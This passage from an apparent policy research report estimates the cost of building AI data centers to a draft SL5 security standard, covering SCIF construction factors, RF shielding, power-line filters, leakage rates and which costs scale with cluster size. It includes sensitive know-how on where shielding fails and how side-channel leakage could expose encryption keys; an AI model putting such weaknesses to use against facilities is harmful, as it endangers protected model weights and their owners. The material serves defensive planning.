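The threat factor accounts for most of the supervision cost. USACE ties it to how closely a construction security team observes the work, with levels of 9 percent, 12.5 percent and 25 percent. The bulletin does not define these levels, but they are presumably the share of the work that the team watches.

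Navy practice suggests that a US project may not need much of this. According to Lynch and Heup, SCIF projects in the United States normally don't require cleared American guards or construction surveillance technicians, who are trained to spot attempts to plant devices, though the construction security plan can require either. Technicians are also unnecessary when the builders hold Top Secret clearances, but cleared builders presumably cost more.

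Removing the threat factor from the Army's model lowers the security administration factor to 0.30 without shielding and 0.40 with it, or about $139 and $185 per square foot. The total added cost for a large US facility then starts at about $460 per square foot, compared with almost $1,250 for a shielded facility under the closest supervision.

A developer aiming for SL5 has reason to expect a figure toward the upper end. The draft standard assumes an attacker with ample money and time, and a construction site is easier to access than a finished building with alarms. Installing expensive shielding would make little sense if unvetted workers then sealed the walls unobserved. A private company could probably reduce the cost by concentrating security on the most sensitive stages, such as closing the walls and installing the cable crossings.

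Government construction budgets can also omit this cost. Lynch and Heup say that the construction project doesn't pay for the accrediting official, the site security manager or the TEMPEST specialist. The Navy command that wants the SCIF should normally pay for surveillance from operating funds. It may choose to pay from the construction budget instead, but it can't split the cost between the two. A company would have to pay for all of these people itself. The security share includes supervision during construction as part of the increment because the developer pays for it once to obtain the finished building.

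### Market prices

Trade publications give SCIF prices that look much simpler to use. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts the average at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that SCIF construction often costs more than $500 per square foot.

Both figures are prices for a whole SCIF, so adding $1,000 per square foot to the cost of an ordinary data center would count some walls, lights and air conditioning twice. The trade publications also don't make clear whether the price includes the building around the SCIF. The $350 price probably doesn't, because it is less than the military's $503 per square foot for an ordinary office building. Many contractors put SCIFs in leased offices, where the landlord has already paid for the structure and the roof.

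If the top figure of $1,000 does cover a complete new building, however, subtracting $503 for an ordinary office leaves about $500, which is within the Army model's range of $324 to $648 for added construction. Under the Army's model, the total before supervision is about $790 per square foot for a large unshielded SCIF and $1,110 for a shielded one. The upper half of the trade range is therefore broadly consistent with the Army's factors, but this is only a weak check because neither publication identifies the projects behind its prices.

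### The 2025 revision of ICD 705

ICD 705 was revised in March 2025, according to Bisnow. In an October 2025 account of the new RF shielding requirements, Stolley and colleagues say the TEMPEST rules also call for honeycomb steel panels on every side of a SCIF, secured conduits and fiber-optic cables. The revision also made smaller changes, including stricter access control and video surveillance, more inventory tracking, and faster responses to radio-frequency incidents.

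Bisnow reports that new restrictions on plumbing are pushing bathrooms and kitchens out of the secure area. An office can easily put these down the hall, but a similar restriction would be much harder for a data hall to meet, because liquid-cooled AI chips need pipes running to them.

Owners of existing SCIFs may face the largest bills. According to Area Development, some will probably strip the space back to its shell to add shielding. Stolley and colleagues say retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding, and they expect delays and higher prices for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers as contractors compete for them. A developer of a new data center can avoid the demolition but would buy from the same suppliers.

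The timetable has changed at least once. An article from the Security Industry Association traces the 2028 deadline to a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence. Contractors were also supposed to write formal compliance plans, but Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, apparently from mid-2026, reports that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center has since withdrawn that requirement. The property firm says the withdrawal reduces certainty but not compliance.

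ODNI's public copy of the directive still has an effective date of May 26, 2010, and Lynch and Heup listed the July 2021 technical specifications as current in October 2024. The new construction details may not be public. If so, a private developer without government sponsorship would have trouble pricing them.

The move toward shielding began before 2025. The Navy made RF countermeasures mandatory for all its new SCIFs in January 2023, according to Lynch and Heup. If shielding is now standard, the Army model's lower construction factor of 0.70 no longer applies to new SCIFs, and the $324 per square foot figure is too low.

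The higher factor of 1.40 is less certain because USACE has only one factor for shielding and doesn't say which kind it covers. NSA 94-106 requires a sealed enclosure on all six sides, as In Compliance Magazine explains, while the ICD 705 documents show only foil-lined walls.

Some critics also think that government requirements cost more than they should. In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, Spangler and Adler argue that agencies fall well short of ICD 705's goals for managing risk. They want officials to apply the directive cost-effectively instead of trying to address every vulnerability.

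A company that certifies its own building could base its security requirements on risk from the start, but it would also be tempted to set them too low.

### From offices to data halls

Multiplying the Army's factors by the price of a data center would overstate the cost of secure construction. An ordinary AI data center costs about $3,200 per square foot without its chips, assuming $12 million and 3,800 square feet per megawatt. Factors of 0.70 and 1.40 would give added construction costs of about $2,200 and $4,400 per square foot, almost seven times the figures based on an office.

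Most of that difference would be a security premium on transformers, generators and chillers, which secure construction hardly changes. USACE avoids this problem by applying the SCIF factors to the office price, whatever kind of building the SCIF is in. In the brigade example, the headquarters has its own price of $161 per square foot, but the factors apply to the office price of $252.40. The office price is also a reasonable stand-in for the price of a data center's shell. Shell and site works cost a little over $500 per square foot by the earlier estimate, close to the $463 used here.

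Even with the right base, a data hall differs from an office in ways that could lower the cost:

- Size: a building of 230,000 square feet has less than a fifth as much outer wall per square foot of floor as a 7,500-square-foot room of the same shape and height. The roof and floor still grow in step with the area, so the saving applies only to part of the barrier.
- Layout: an office SCIF may contain many small rooms and doors, while a data hall is mostly open space.
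- Sound: people rarely discuss secrets between rows of loud servers. If the hall needed no acoustic protection, the unshielded construction factor would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, or about $185 per square foot. The draft SL5 standard currently requires sound insulation around every Red Zone, however.

Power and cooling have the opposite effect. A megawatt of IT load per 3,800 square feet averages about 260 watts per square foot across the entire building, and the density is higher in the computing hall. The Army's factors allow for the ducts and cables of an office, which needs far less power and cooling, and they can't be used to estimate the cost of a data hall's extra duct and cable crossings.

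Dunton describes data center campuses where operators start running one hall while builders are still working on the next. An ordinary site can manage this with temporary cameras and access controls. At a secure site, the developer would have to keep builders away from a working Red Zone while monitoring their work on the next one. It could put each hall inside its own barrier, which would require more walls and entrances, or finish the whole building before switching anything on, which would leave expensive chips idle. The 2012 model has no factor for either choice.

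## What protection against electromagnetic leakage costs

No one appears to have published a price for shielding an AI data hall to the strictest US specification, and the two closest estimates differ widely. A rough 2026 estimate for light enclosures around AI racks is $30,000 to $130,000 per megawatt of IT load. The Army model's shielding factor, applied to the whole floor, gives about $1.2 million per megawatt. "Shielding" can mean foil behind drywall or a sealed steel box. Most of the expense is in the doors, pipes and cables that pass through the barrier, because the metal itself is cheap.

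### How equipment leaks information

Changing currents inside a computer give off faint radio signals, which can carry traces of the data it is processing. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) describes several ways for those signals to leave a building. A receiver may pick them up directly. A nearby cable may also pick them up and carry them outside, or a radio transmitter may pick them up and amplify them. The computer's changing demand for power also leaves small ripples on the mains supply.

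Currie considers cables the more serious risk, because radio emissions fade quickly with distance while a cable can carry a signal far beyond the fence. He says that sensitive equipment could read signals from a mains cable several miles away. He cites no measurement for this claim, and he is a director of MPE, which makes filters to prevent such leakage.

Leakage threatens small secrets more than large ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) uses 5,000 bits per second as an example leakage rate. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 50 years. Real leakage could be much faster or slower, and an eavesdropper rarely gets a clean copy of a key. But a terabyte is about 30 billion times the size of a key, so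 the weights would take far longer to leak at any plausible rate.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, likewise treats emissions mainly as a threat to secrets such as encryption keys, and says the size of model weights makes them harder to take covertly. A stolen key would still endanger the weights, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy could use the key to decrypt it.

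Shielding only the few machines that manage keys would be cheap, but it probably wouldn't be enough. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to store its own keys and decrypt data only inside the chip, so every rack would contain keys, which are small enough to leak. There is no public information on how strongly those racks leak. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended, and notes that proprietary designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. Without that information, a developer can't calculate how much shielding it needs and has to choose a standard instead.

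### Decibels

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), which express how much weaker a signal is after passing through the barrier:

*Attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power before ÷ power after)*

If one watt reaches the inside of a wall and a ten-billionth of a watt gets through, the ratio is 10 billion, or 10¹⁰. The decibel figure is ten times the logarithm of that ratio, so the wall provides 100 dB of shielding. Each additional 10 dB cuts the escaping power by a factor of ten, so a 50 dB wall lets through 100,000 times as much power as a 100 dB wall.

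### The main options

| Protection | What it requires | What drives the price |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled distance | Land on which no outsider can place a receiver | Land and guarding a longer perimeter |
| Foil-lined walls | Foil between layers of drywall | Labor at seams and openings |
| Six-sided enclosure | Welded steel or bolted panels on the walls, floor and ceiling | Specialist assembly, doors and testing |
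| Power-line filters | A filter wherever a power cable crosses the barrier | The current in each cable, and small production runs |
| Treated entries | A special fitting for each pipe, duct or fiber | The number and width of the openings |
| Shielded racks | A small enclosure with its own filters and fittings | The number of racks and of connections to each |

The first option relies on the signal weakening as it crosses open ground. The others contain the signal, and a developer has to combine several of them, because a steel room with an unfiltered power cable still leaks along the cable, and a filter does little if the signal can escape through an open wall.

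### Foil walls and sealed enclosures

The ICD 705 wall design places foil between two layers of drywall and folds it six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling, according to In Compliance Magazine. The screws that hold the outer drywall pierce the foil. The basic design leaves the rest of the floor and ceiling unshielded, and most pipes and cables pass through without treatment. The foil product named in the government's specifications provides less than 100 dB of shielding above about 1.5 GHz, even according to the manufacturer's own data.

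NSA 94-106 sets shielding requirements for enclosures from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, including 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. The document isn't public, but the magazine says that meeting it requires a shield on all six sides of the enclosure, special doors, filters on the wiring and treatment of every opening. Builders often assemble these enclosures from modular panels.

*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) compares measurements from two finished or nearly finished facilities. One followed NSA 94-106. The other used the ICD 705 foil wall, but its builders also shielded the floor and ceiling, added RF doors and filters, and treated the openings. The NSA 94-106 facility still performed better by an average of at least 55 dB, and by as much as 80 dB. A 55 dB difference means the foil facility let through more than 300,000 times as much power.

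The comparison covered only two buildings and was uneven. The foil facility had windows, and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB of shielding at the frequencies that mattered to the project. But it was tested before its outer drywall was installed, and the drywall screws would probably have weakened the shield further. Joel Kellogg, who wrote the magazine's first article, works for the shielding manufacturer ETS-Lindgren, which has an interest in persuading customers that foil isn't enough.

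Davis Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements*, a contractor's guide to the recent changes, says SCIFs must now achieve at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz and pass a third-party test. In Compliance Magazine says ICD 705 sets no performance figure. Its first article on the subject dates from 2021, so the contractor's number may come from the 2025 revision, but no public government text confirms it. A room with 40 dB of shielding would let through a million times as much power as one with 100 dB.

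A stricter shielding target can change a building's design, including its doors. Davis Construction calls for doors rated for both radio signals and sound. According to In Compliance Magazine, however, no door on the market meets both NSA shielding levels and the usual acoustic requirement for a SCIF. Fitting an approved high-security lock into an RF door also usually means taking the lock apart, which voids its security rating. Builders therefore install two doors, one for sound and locks and another for radio signals, and need a vestibule or a deeper frame to hold them. The draft SL5 standard already requires a vestibule at every entrance, which might cover some of this cost.

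Steel accounts for very little of the price of a shielded enclosure. By the MIRI Technical Governance Team's figures, a solid sheet of mild steel one millimeter thick would in theory weaken an 800 MHz signal by more than 1,200 dB. The raw steel for an enclosure around eight racks would cost $310 to $445, or about 50 cents per square foot of panel. Seams and openings limit real enclosures to about 100 dB, and they require most of the skilled work.

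### Filters and openings

An open metal tube, or waveguide, blocks radio waves longer than about 1.7 times its diameter. To block 10 GHz signals, whose waves are 3 cm long, the tube must be less than about 1.8 cm wide and long enough for the signal to die away inside it. Optical fiber fits easily through such a tube, so *In Compliance Magazine* recommends bringing data in on fiber through inexpensive waveguides instead of filtering copper lines. AI clusters already use a lot of fiber, so data is one of the cheaper services to bring through the shielding.

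Air ducts are far too wide to block signals as single tubes, so builders fill them with a honeycomb of narrow metal cells, which also slows the air. A power cable needs a filter that passes the 50 or 60 Hz supply and blocks higher frequencies, because its copper would carry signals straight through a waveguide.

According to Currie, ordinary commercial filters cover frequencies up to about 30 MHz, while the industry benchmark for TEMPEST filters on a mains supply is 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. His company makes TEMPEST filters for currents from 16 to 4,800 amperes. They take up space, waste some power, and are hard to replace once they are deep inside a building.

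Changes in power demand slower than 10 kHz can still pass through such a filter. The draft SL5 standard addresses them by requiring dedicated power conditioning for Red Zones, but doesn't specify the equipment. Batteries or other devices that separate the computers from the incoming supply could provide some of this conditioning. Large data centers often buy battery-backed supplies anyway, so not all of the cost would count toward the secure-facility increment.

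### What AI racks change

Thiergart and colleagues call for shielding around the Red Zone and more shielding, built to the NSA 94-106 specification, around each rack in the Weight Enclave. The draft places training, fine-tuning, inference and research on a model's internals in the enclave. On a cluster built for these jobs, nearly every AI chip would have to be in a shielded rack. Only machines running separate research experiments could stay outside the enclave.

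Shielding each rack separately would require tens of thousands of fittings. The MIRI Technical Governance Team counts 64 power cables for a group of eight Nvidia racks, or eight per rack. At that rate, a one-gigawatt cluster with 7,000 racks would have 56,000 power cables to filter. If each rack had one coolant pipe in and one out, there would also be 14,000 pipe openings.

At the building's perimeter, the connections are fewer but much larger. A three-phase supply at 480 volts and 4,800 amperes carries about 4 MW:

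*√3 × 480 volts × 4,800 amperes ≈ 4 MW*

Supplying one gigawatt would take about 250 such feeds at full load, plus spares, each with filters at the top of the range Currie describes. Bringing power in at a higher voltage would reduce the current, but the developer would need filters rated for that voltage and space for transformers inside the barrier.

An enclosure around eight racks is a possible compromise. If the developer put the power distribution equipment inside it, a single feed of about 1,400 amperes could supply all eight racks. The cluster would then need about 875 enclosures, each with its own set of filters, not counting spares. However, the draft calls for shielded racks, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't determined whether a larger enclosure would be sufficient.

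The cooling pipes are harder to plan for, because experts disagree about how to treat them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests electrically connecting metal pipes and the coolant itself to the enclosure so that they don't carry signals out. Davis Construction recommends a non-conductive break where a pipe crosses the barrier, often combined with a waveguide. *In Compliance Magazine* warns that simply bonding the shield to a pipe will probably weaken the shield. Office SCIFs have few enough pipes for a specialist to deal with each one, but a liquid-cooled AI cluster would need a design that crews could repeat thousands of times.

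Even the supports for pipes and cables can cause leaks. Contractors often hang them from threaded rods fixed through the ceiling, which In Compliance Magazine says can put hundreds or thousands of holes in the shield. Supporting them from a frame inside the enclosure would avoid many of these holes. The magazine also advises routing pipes and cables around the shielded space if they don't serve it.

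A developer might save money by dropping one of the two layers. If every rack reached 100 dB, a shielded hall would add little protection against a receiver outside the building. If the hall reached 100 dB instead, shielding the racks would mainly protect against a device hidden inside the Red Zone. SL5 includes attacks by insiders, so that protection has some value, but it may not justify the cost of 56,000 filters.

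### Published prices

The estimate of $30,000 to $130,000 per megawatt comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which puts the parts for its design at roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, this is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. The estimate includes sheet-metal enclosures, filters, sensors, and jammers that cover stray signals with noise. It leaves out guards and inspections and assumes mass production for AI clusters around the world.

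The MIRI Technical Governance Team's design wouldn't meet the draft SL5 standard. It is meant for a future in which countries inspect one another's data centers to verify compliance with an AI agreement. The inspectors want to stop the site's owner from running secret AI work, which takes a lot of communication, so the design tolerates a leak of several thousand bits per second. A cryptographic key could leak almost at once at that rate. The team chose lighter enclosures partly because the airflow, heavy power cables and many fibers that AI racks need would make the 100 dB standard difficult to meet.

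Its estimate is also preliminary, based on three weeks of research. Power filters are probably the largest expense, but manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand, so their price at volume is hard to predict. The low end of the range is based on the price of a filter's components, doubled to allow for assembly and testing.

The Army model's $1.2 million per megawatt is nine to 40 times as high, and is based on offices with far fewer pipes and cables. Neither figure includes NSA 94-106 racks, which seem to have no public price. With seven racks per megawatt, each $100,000 spent on shielding a rack would add $700,000 per megawatt, or about 1.8 percent of the cluster's total cost. At $500,000 per rack, the share would be more than 8 percent. The rack requirement could therefore cost more than all other secure construction combined, or relatively little if manufacturers learned to mass-produce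 the enclosures.

Secrecy helps explain the lack of published prices. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), its design criteria for secure facilities, says TEMPEST countermeasures are classified at Confidential or higher when linked to a physical location. A contractor that shielded a large government computing hall might not be able to publish what it installed, let alone a cost breakdown.

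Commercial standards haven't created much demand either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. The think tank found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. It suggests developers start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and add requirements for AI clusters.

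NIST's main catalog of controls covers emanations, but the control quoted by Thiergart and colleagues requires organizations to follow national policy according to the category or classification of their information. It gives a company with no classified information no shielding level, in decibels, to meet. In Europe, according to West in *Beyond Firewalls*, ISO 27001 leaves the need for shielding to a risk assessment, the EU's NIS2 directive doesn't mention it, and the UK's security agencies don't require it for commercial data centers. West works for a company that sells shielding, but his reading agrees with the think tank's.

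### Whether a large campus could replace shielding

In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. Moving a receiver from 10 meters to 1 kilometer away makes the signal 10,000 times weaker, a loss of 40 dB. If Davis Construction is right about the new minimum for SCIFs, a kilometer of empty land would protect against radio leakage about as well as a compliant wall. A loss of 100 dB would take 1,000 kilometers.

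A square 1,200-acre site, the size of the one in Shackelford County, would measure about 2.2 kilometers on each side, so a building in the center would be roughly 1.1 kilometers from the fence. The land would cost only about $150,000 per megawatt at average prices. But doubling the area would increase the distance to the fence by just 41 percent, which adds 3 dB of attenuation. A developer would also want to fill a large site with data centers, some of them near the edge.

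Distance can best replace foil on a remote campus with a single owner. It doesn't stop signals that travel along power lines, and it works only if guards can keep receivers out of visitors' and contractors' vehicles. It fails in a shared building, where a rival could rent the space next door. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in Lawfare that American and Chinese companies already lease space in the same data centers, where someone could plant a spying device nearby.

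Government practice takes some account of a facility's location. Currie says most secure areas rely on normal building materials and on physical security that keeps eavesdroppers away. Under the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive's 2012 technical specifications, a fenced compound with controlled gates is one of the outer layers that can justify lighter SCIF construction. But that rule is about detecting intruders before they break in, and someone with a radio receiver may be able to eavesdrop without entering.

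Decisions on shielding begin with a TEMPEST questionnaire, which the site security manager submits during planning. A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews it and recommends countermeasures to the accrediting official, who weighs any protection beyond the minimum against its cost. The questionnaire once referred to "inspectable space", the surrounding area in which security staff could detect or stop an eavesdropper. Officials removed those references in 2012 at the request of a TEMPEST advisory group, according to the change log in ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, which gives no reason for the change.

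Builders can't easily predict what protection a facility will need. Phil Chance, who runs a company that builds SCIFs, writes in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says* that there are too few TEMPEST specialists and that their guidance varies from project to project. He says he has communicated directly with only one such specialist while consulting on hundreds of projects. He also describes a November 2022 memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency required shielding on every surface of all SCIFs, old and new. The agency withdrew the memo four days later but told planners to allow for shielding in future projects.

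Under the draft SL5 standard, a company would certify its own building, and the list of changes to the government process includes no replacement for the TEMPEST specialist. The draft says that the outer layers of security should influence site choice and building layout, but it still requires RF shielding for Red Zones and has no provision for reducing that shielding in exchange for greater distance. A company that wanted to rely on a large campus instead would have to justify the exception itself, preferably with measurements of how much its own racks leak.

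## Which security costs grow with the cluster and which stay fixed

Doubling a cluster by adding halls roughly doubles the cost of securing it, because the developer needs twice as many walls, filters and shielded racks. Doubling the power of each rack instead adds the same IT load but requires little extra wall. A developer can also save money by securing only part of the cluster, but a large training run limits how small that part can be.

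### What makes each cost rise

Security measures fall into seven groups according to what drives their cost. Only the capital costs count toward the secure-facility increment.

| Cost driver | Capital costs | Running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Design, construction security plan, accreditation, control room | Control room staff, guards, renewal of the security certificate |
| Length of the perimeter | Fences, gates, sensors | Patrols, repairs |
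| Floor area | Secure walls, floors and ceilings, RF shielding, alarms, supervision of the builders | Shielding tests, alarm maintenance |
| Power and cooling | Power-line filters, entries for pipes and ducts | Filter replacement, power lost in the filters |
| Number of racks | Shielded enclosures with their own filters and fittings | Resealing and testing after repairs |
| Links between buildings | Encryptors, protected conduit | Conduit inspections, key changes |
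| Turnover of staff and equipment | None | Vetting, escorts, inspection of new parts |

Site costs are the closest to fixed. If the design, security plan and control room cost a hypothetical $50 million in total, they would add $500,000 per megawatt at a 100 MW site but only $50,000 per megawatt at a 1,000 MW site. A developer that repeats one building design across a campus also pays for most of the design work only once.

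Accreditation involves much the same paperwork at any size, but a delay costs more at a large site because more chips sit idle. Area Development puts the usual wait for a SCIF at 12 to 18 months and warns that it could double under the new rules. A company that certified its own building under the draft SL5 standard could avoid the government's queue, but it would still need the inspections and corrections that take up part of the wait.

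Fence length grows more slowly than site area. If a square site doubles in area, its perimeter grows by only 41 percent. The 1,200-acre site in Shackelford County would need about 8.8 kilometers of fence if it were square. At an assumed $5,000 per meter for fencing, sensors and a patrol road, that comes to $44 million, or $22,000 per megawatt for the planned 2 GW. Even at several times that price, the fence would cost far less than the Army model's estimate for shielding.

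Links between buildings can grow faster than the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues want each connection between facilities to pass through at least two encryptors from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Each end of the link presumably needs its own pair. Joining Abilene's eight buildings in a chain takes seven links, but joining every building directly to every other takes 28:

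*Number of direct links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, where n is the number of buildings*

Connecting New Carlisle's 30 buildings takes at least 29 links, and linking every pair directly would take 435. Network designers can limit the number of links by routing traffic through a few hubs, and many links can share a trench. The cost of protected conduit therefore depends more on the campus layout than on the number of links.

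Staffing costs are partly fixed and partly variable. If the draft standard's two-person rule applies around the clock, each Red Zone needs 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees, whether it holds ten racks or a thousand. Splitting a site into ten Red Zones would multiply that minimum by ten. The cost of escorts grows with the number of racks, because more racks mean more equipment failures. Vetting is also a recurring cost, as Thiergart and colleagues call for rescreening every 18 months at the lowest clearance level and every 13 months at the highest.

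The cost of inspecting hardware for tampering depends on what the inspectors fear. The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives a formula for the chance that a random sample contains at least one bad device:

*Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Here *p* is the fraction of devices that someone has tampered with and *n* is the number inspected, and the formula assumes that an inspection always detects tampering. If 1 percent of the devices have been altered, a sample of about 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding one, however large the cluster is. A sample of that size suits treaty inspections, because a cheating country would need a lot of altered hardware, but a spy might need only a few altered chips. If ten of the roughly 500,000 chips in a one-gigawatt cluster were altered, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of all the chips to have the same chance of finding one. Inspections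 that destroy the equipment would be far too expensive at that scale, since taking apart just ten racks could cost tens of millions of dollars.

### How shielding grows with the hall

The surface of a six-sided enclosure follows from its dimensions:

*Shielded surface = 2 × (length × width + length × height + width × height)*

A hall measuring 100 by 100 by 10 meters needs 24,000 square meters of shielding, or 2.4 square meters per square meter of floor. A room measuring 10 by 10 by 3 meters needs 320 square meters, or 3.2 per square meter of floor. The hall has a hundred times as much floor but needs only a quarter less shielding per square meter of floor.

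Savings are small because the floor and ceiling grow in step with the area. For a square hall, the ratio is:

*Shielding per unit of floor = 2 + 4 × height ÷ length of one side*

In a single-story hall, the floor and ceiling together need 2 square meters of shielding per square meter of floor, whatever the hall's size. The walls add to that, but they add less per square meter of floor as the hall gets wider. An average New Carlisle building of 230,000 square feet would be about 146 meters on each side if it were square and had one story. With a 10-meter ceiling, it would need 2.27 square meters of shielding per square meter of floor.

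The Army's costing model also implies modest economies of scale. For a shielded facility in the United States, the model's construction factor falls 18 percent, from 1.70 in the smallest size class to 1.40 in the largest. The factor does not fall further above 50,000 square feet.

Building upward saves more shielding per square meter of floor than building outward. If the 100-meter hall had a second story and one enclosure surrounded both stories, it would need 28,000 square meters of shielding for 20,000 square meters of floor, or 1.4 square meters of shielding per square meter of floor. Two separate halls with the same total floor area would need 48,000. The saving might disappear if the upper floor had to be much stronger to carry the racks and coolant, and the extra structure would cost money at an ordinary site too.

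If a Weight Enclave needed its own room, splitting the 100-meter hall into two separately shielded rooms would increase the total shielding area from 24,000 to 26,000 square meters, or about 8 percent. The loss of flexibility might matter more, because the developer couldn't easily move the wall when it needed more racks on one side.

The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-232A* allows emanations to be contained around a single piece of equipment, in racks and cabinets, in a screened room, or around the entire facility. Moving the barrier inward greatly reduces the amount of metal needed. The rack in ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* is about 51 inches deep, 24 wide and 82 high, so its surface area is 9.5 square meters. Seven such racks, enough for one megawatt, have a combined surface of 67 square meters. The 100-meter hall would hold about 28 MW at New Carlisle's density,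 so it needs about 850 square meters of shielding per megawatt.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed enclosure for eight racks uses 68 square meters of panels, or about 60 square meters per megawatt. Enclosing each rack separately would take only slightly more metal, so the main saving is in the openings.

Existing shielded racks may not suit AI chips. ETS-Lindgren advertises up to 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz for its 5260 rack, while the draft SL5 standard requires 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The rack's optional cooling is a fan tray, which suggests it was designed for much less than the 120 kW of a GB200 rack. ETS-Lindgren (2026) also sells a larger enclosure system, Red Edge, with filtered entries for power, data and cooling. It is advertised as providing at least 80 dB up to 10 GHz, and an 80 dB enclosure lets through 100 times as much signal power as a 100 dB one. Such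 a product would suffice only if the final SL5 standard required less than the full NSA specification.

### More halls or more power per rack

A developer can double its IT load by building a second hall, or by filling the first one with racks that each draw twice the power. The cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, so chip spending roughly doubles in both cases, but security spending does not.

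| Cost driver | Twice as many halls | Twice the power per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Little change | Little change |
| Length of the perimeter | Up by about 40% | Little change |
| Secure floor area | Doubles | Little change |
| Power and cooling | Doubles | Doubles |
| Number of racks | Doubles | No change |
| Links between buildings | At least doubles | Little change |
| Turnover of staff and equipment | Roughly doubles | Depends on how often parts fail |

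For the 28 MW hall, chips and networking cost about $730 million at Epoch AI's prices. Adding a second hall raises that cost to almost $1.5 billion and doubles the shielding from 24,000 to 48,000 square meters, so the shielding stays at about 850 square meters per megawatt. If the developer instead doubles the power of the racks in the first hall, the hardware cost rises by the same amount, but the shielding stays at 24,000 square meters, or about 425 square meters per megawatt.

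Vera Rubin, the next generation of chips, needs about half as many racks per megawatt as the GB200. If the price of each shielded rack stayed the same, a developer would pay about half as much per megawatt. That price will probably rise, though, because each enclosure would need filters for twice the current and fittings for more coolant.

Doubling the power per rack won't halve the size of the building either, because the estimate of 3,800 square feet per megawatt includes electrical rooms and cooling equipment, which grow with the power supply. The change saves the most on security if the developer can leave that equipment outside the secure area.

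Denser racks can also add security costs when the developer replaces its chips. The walls and most of the shielding can stay, but if the new racks draw more power, workers may have to install larger filters and cut new pipe openings in a shield that has already passed its tests. Leaving spare sealed openings during construction would avoid some of this work, but the developer would pay early for capacity it might never use.

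### How much of the cluster must be secure

The covered fraction is the share of the cluster's floor area that the developer must build to the secure standard. The table shows how it might vary for a one-gigawatt cluster with 3.8 million square feet of floor and 7,000 racks. It assumes that the computing halls take up half the floor, the training run uses 600 MW, a quarter of the racks are set aside for experiments, and the inference room holds eight racks.

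| What the developer secures | Secure floor area | Covered fraction | Racks with their own shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the buildings | 3.8 million sq ft | 100% | 7,000 |
| The computing halls | 1.9 million sq ft | 50% | 7,000 |
| The computing halls, with a quarter of the racks used only for experiments | 1.9 million sq ft | 50% | 5,250 |
| Halls for a 600 MW training run | 1.1 million sq ft | 30% | 4,200 |
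| A single room for inference | 1,100 sq ft | 0.03% | 8 |

The draft SL5 standard allows a developer to secure only the halls. Thiergart and colleagues call an area with no network path to protected information a Black Zone, and they let it share a building with a Red Zone. Transformers, chillers and generators could therefore stay outside the Red Zone if their control systems ran on a separate network. But the draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that serve several Red Zones, and a strict rule could bring some of this equipment inside a Red Zone or require separate sets.

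Assigning machines to research experiments reduces the number of racks that need shielding but not the secure floor area, because those machines still need a Red Zone. A developer can lower the share of the cluster that needs secure space only by moving work off the protected network.

The strictest protection applies to "covered models," those that pass capability thresholds the company itself sets. The company therefore partly controls how much of the cluster it can move outside that protection. A lower threshold would bring in more of the cluster, possibly nearly all of it.

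Thiergart and colleagues also limit how fast data can physically leave the enclave, so that a thief who defeated the other defenses still couldn't extract the weights in a reasonable time. The limit can pull more racks into the enclave, because a system that exchanges a lot of data with the model has to sit beside it. Developers can avoid moving some of those racks by sending out less data, such as a final answer without the model's intermediate reasoning. The draft also suggests that the protected model could write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

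Serving customers is harder to fit into the design because the protected network has no outside connections. A developer could run a less capable model for the public in an ordinary hall, but running the covered model there would put a copy of its weights outside SL5 protection. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, for which using a model internally is worth more than selling access. Such a developer might devote most of its cluster to protected work, so the covered fraction could be high when security matters most.

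RAND (2024) urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects companies to confine them to data centers. The draft standard would require developers to remove any stray copy of a covered model or build a Red Zone around it.

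### Offices and research secrets

SL5's strictest rules would affect only small groups at an AI lab, according to Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, because most work there doesn't require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. Putting an entire organization in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested," he said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

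Putting employees in secure offices would greatly change how they work but add little to construction costs. If 1,000 employees needed 150 square feet each, their offices would cover 150,000 square feet, an area equal to about 4 percent of the cluster's. Offices may cost more per square foot, however, because they have more rooms and doors and are often in expensive cities.

The draft standard seems to affect more people than Nevo describes, because researchers who never access the weights may still need the protected network, and therefore a Red Zone, for their experiments.

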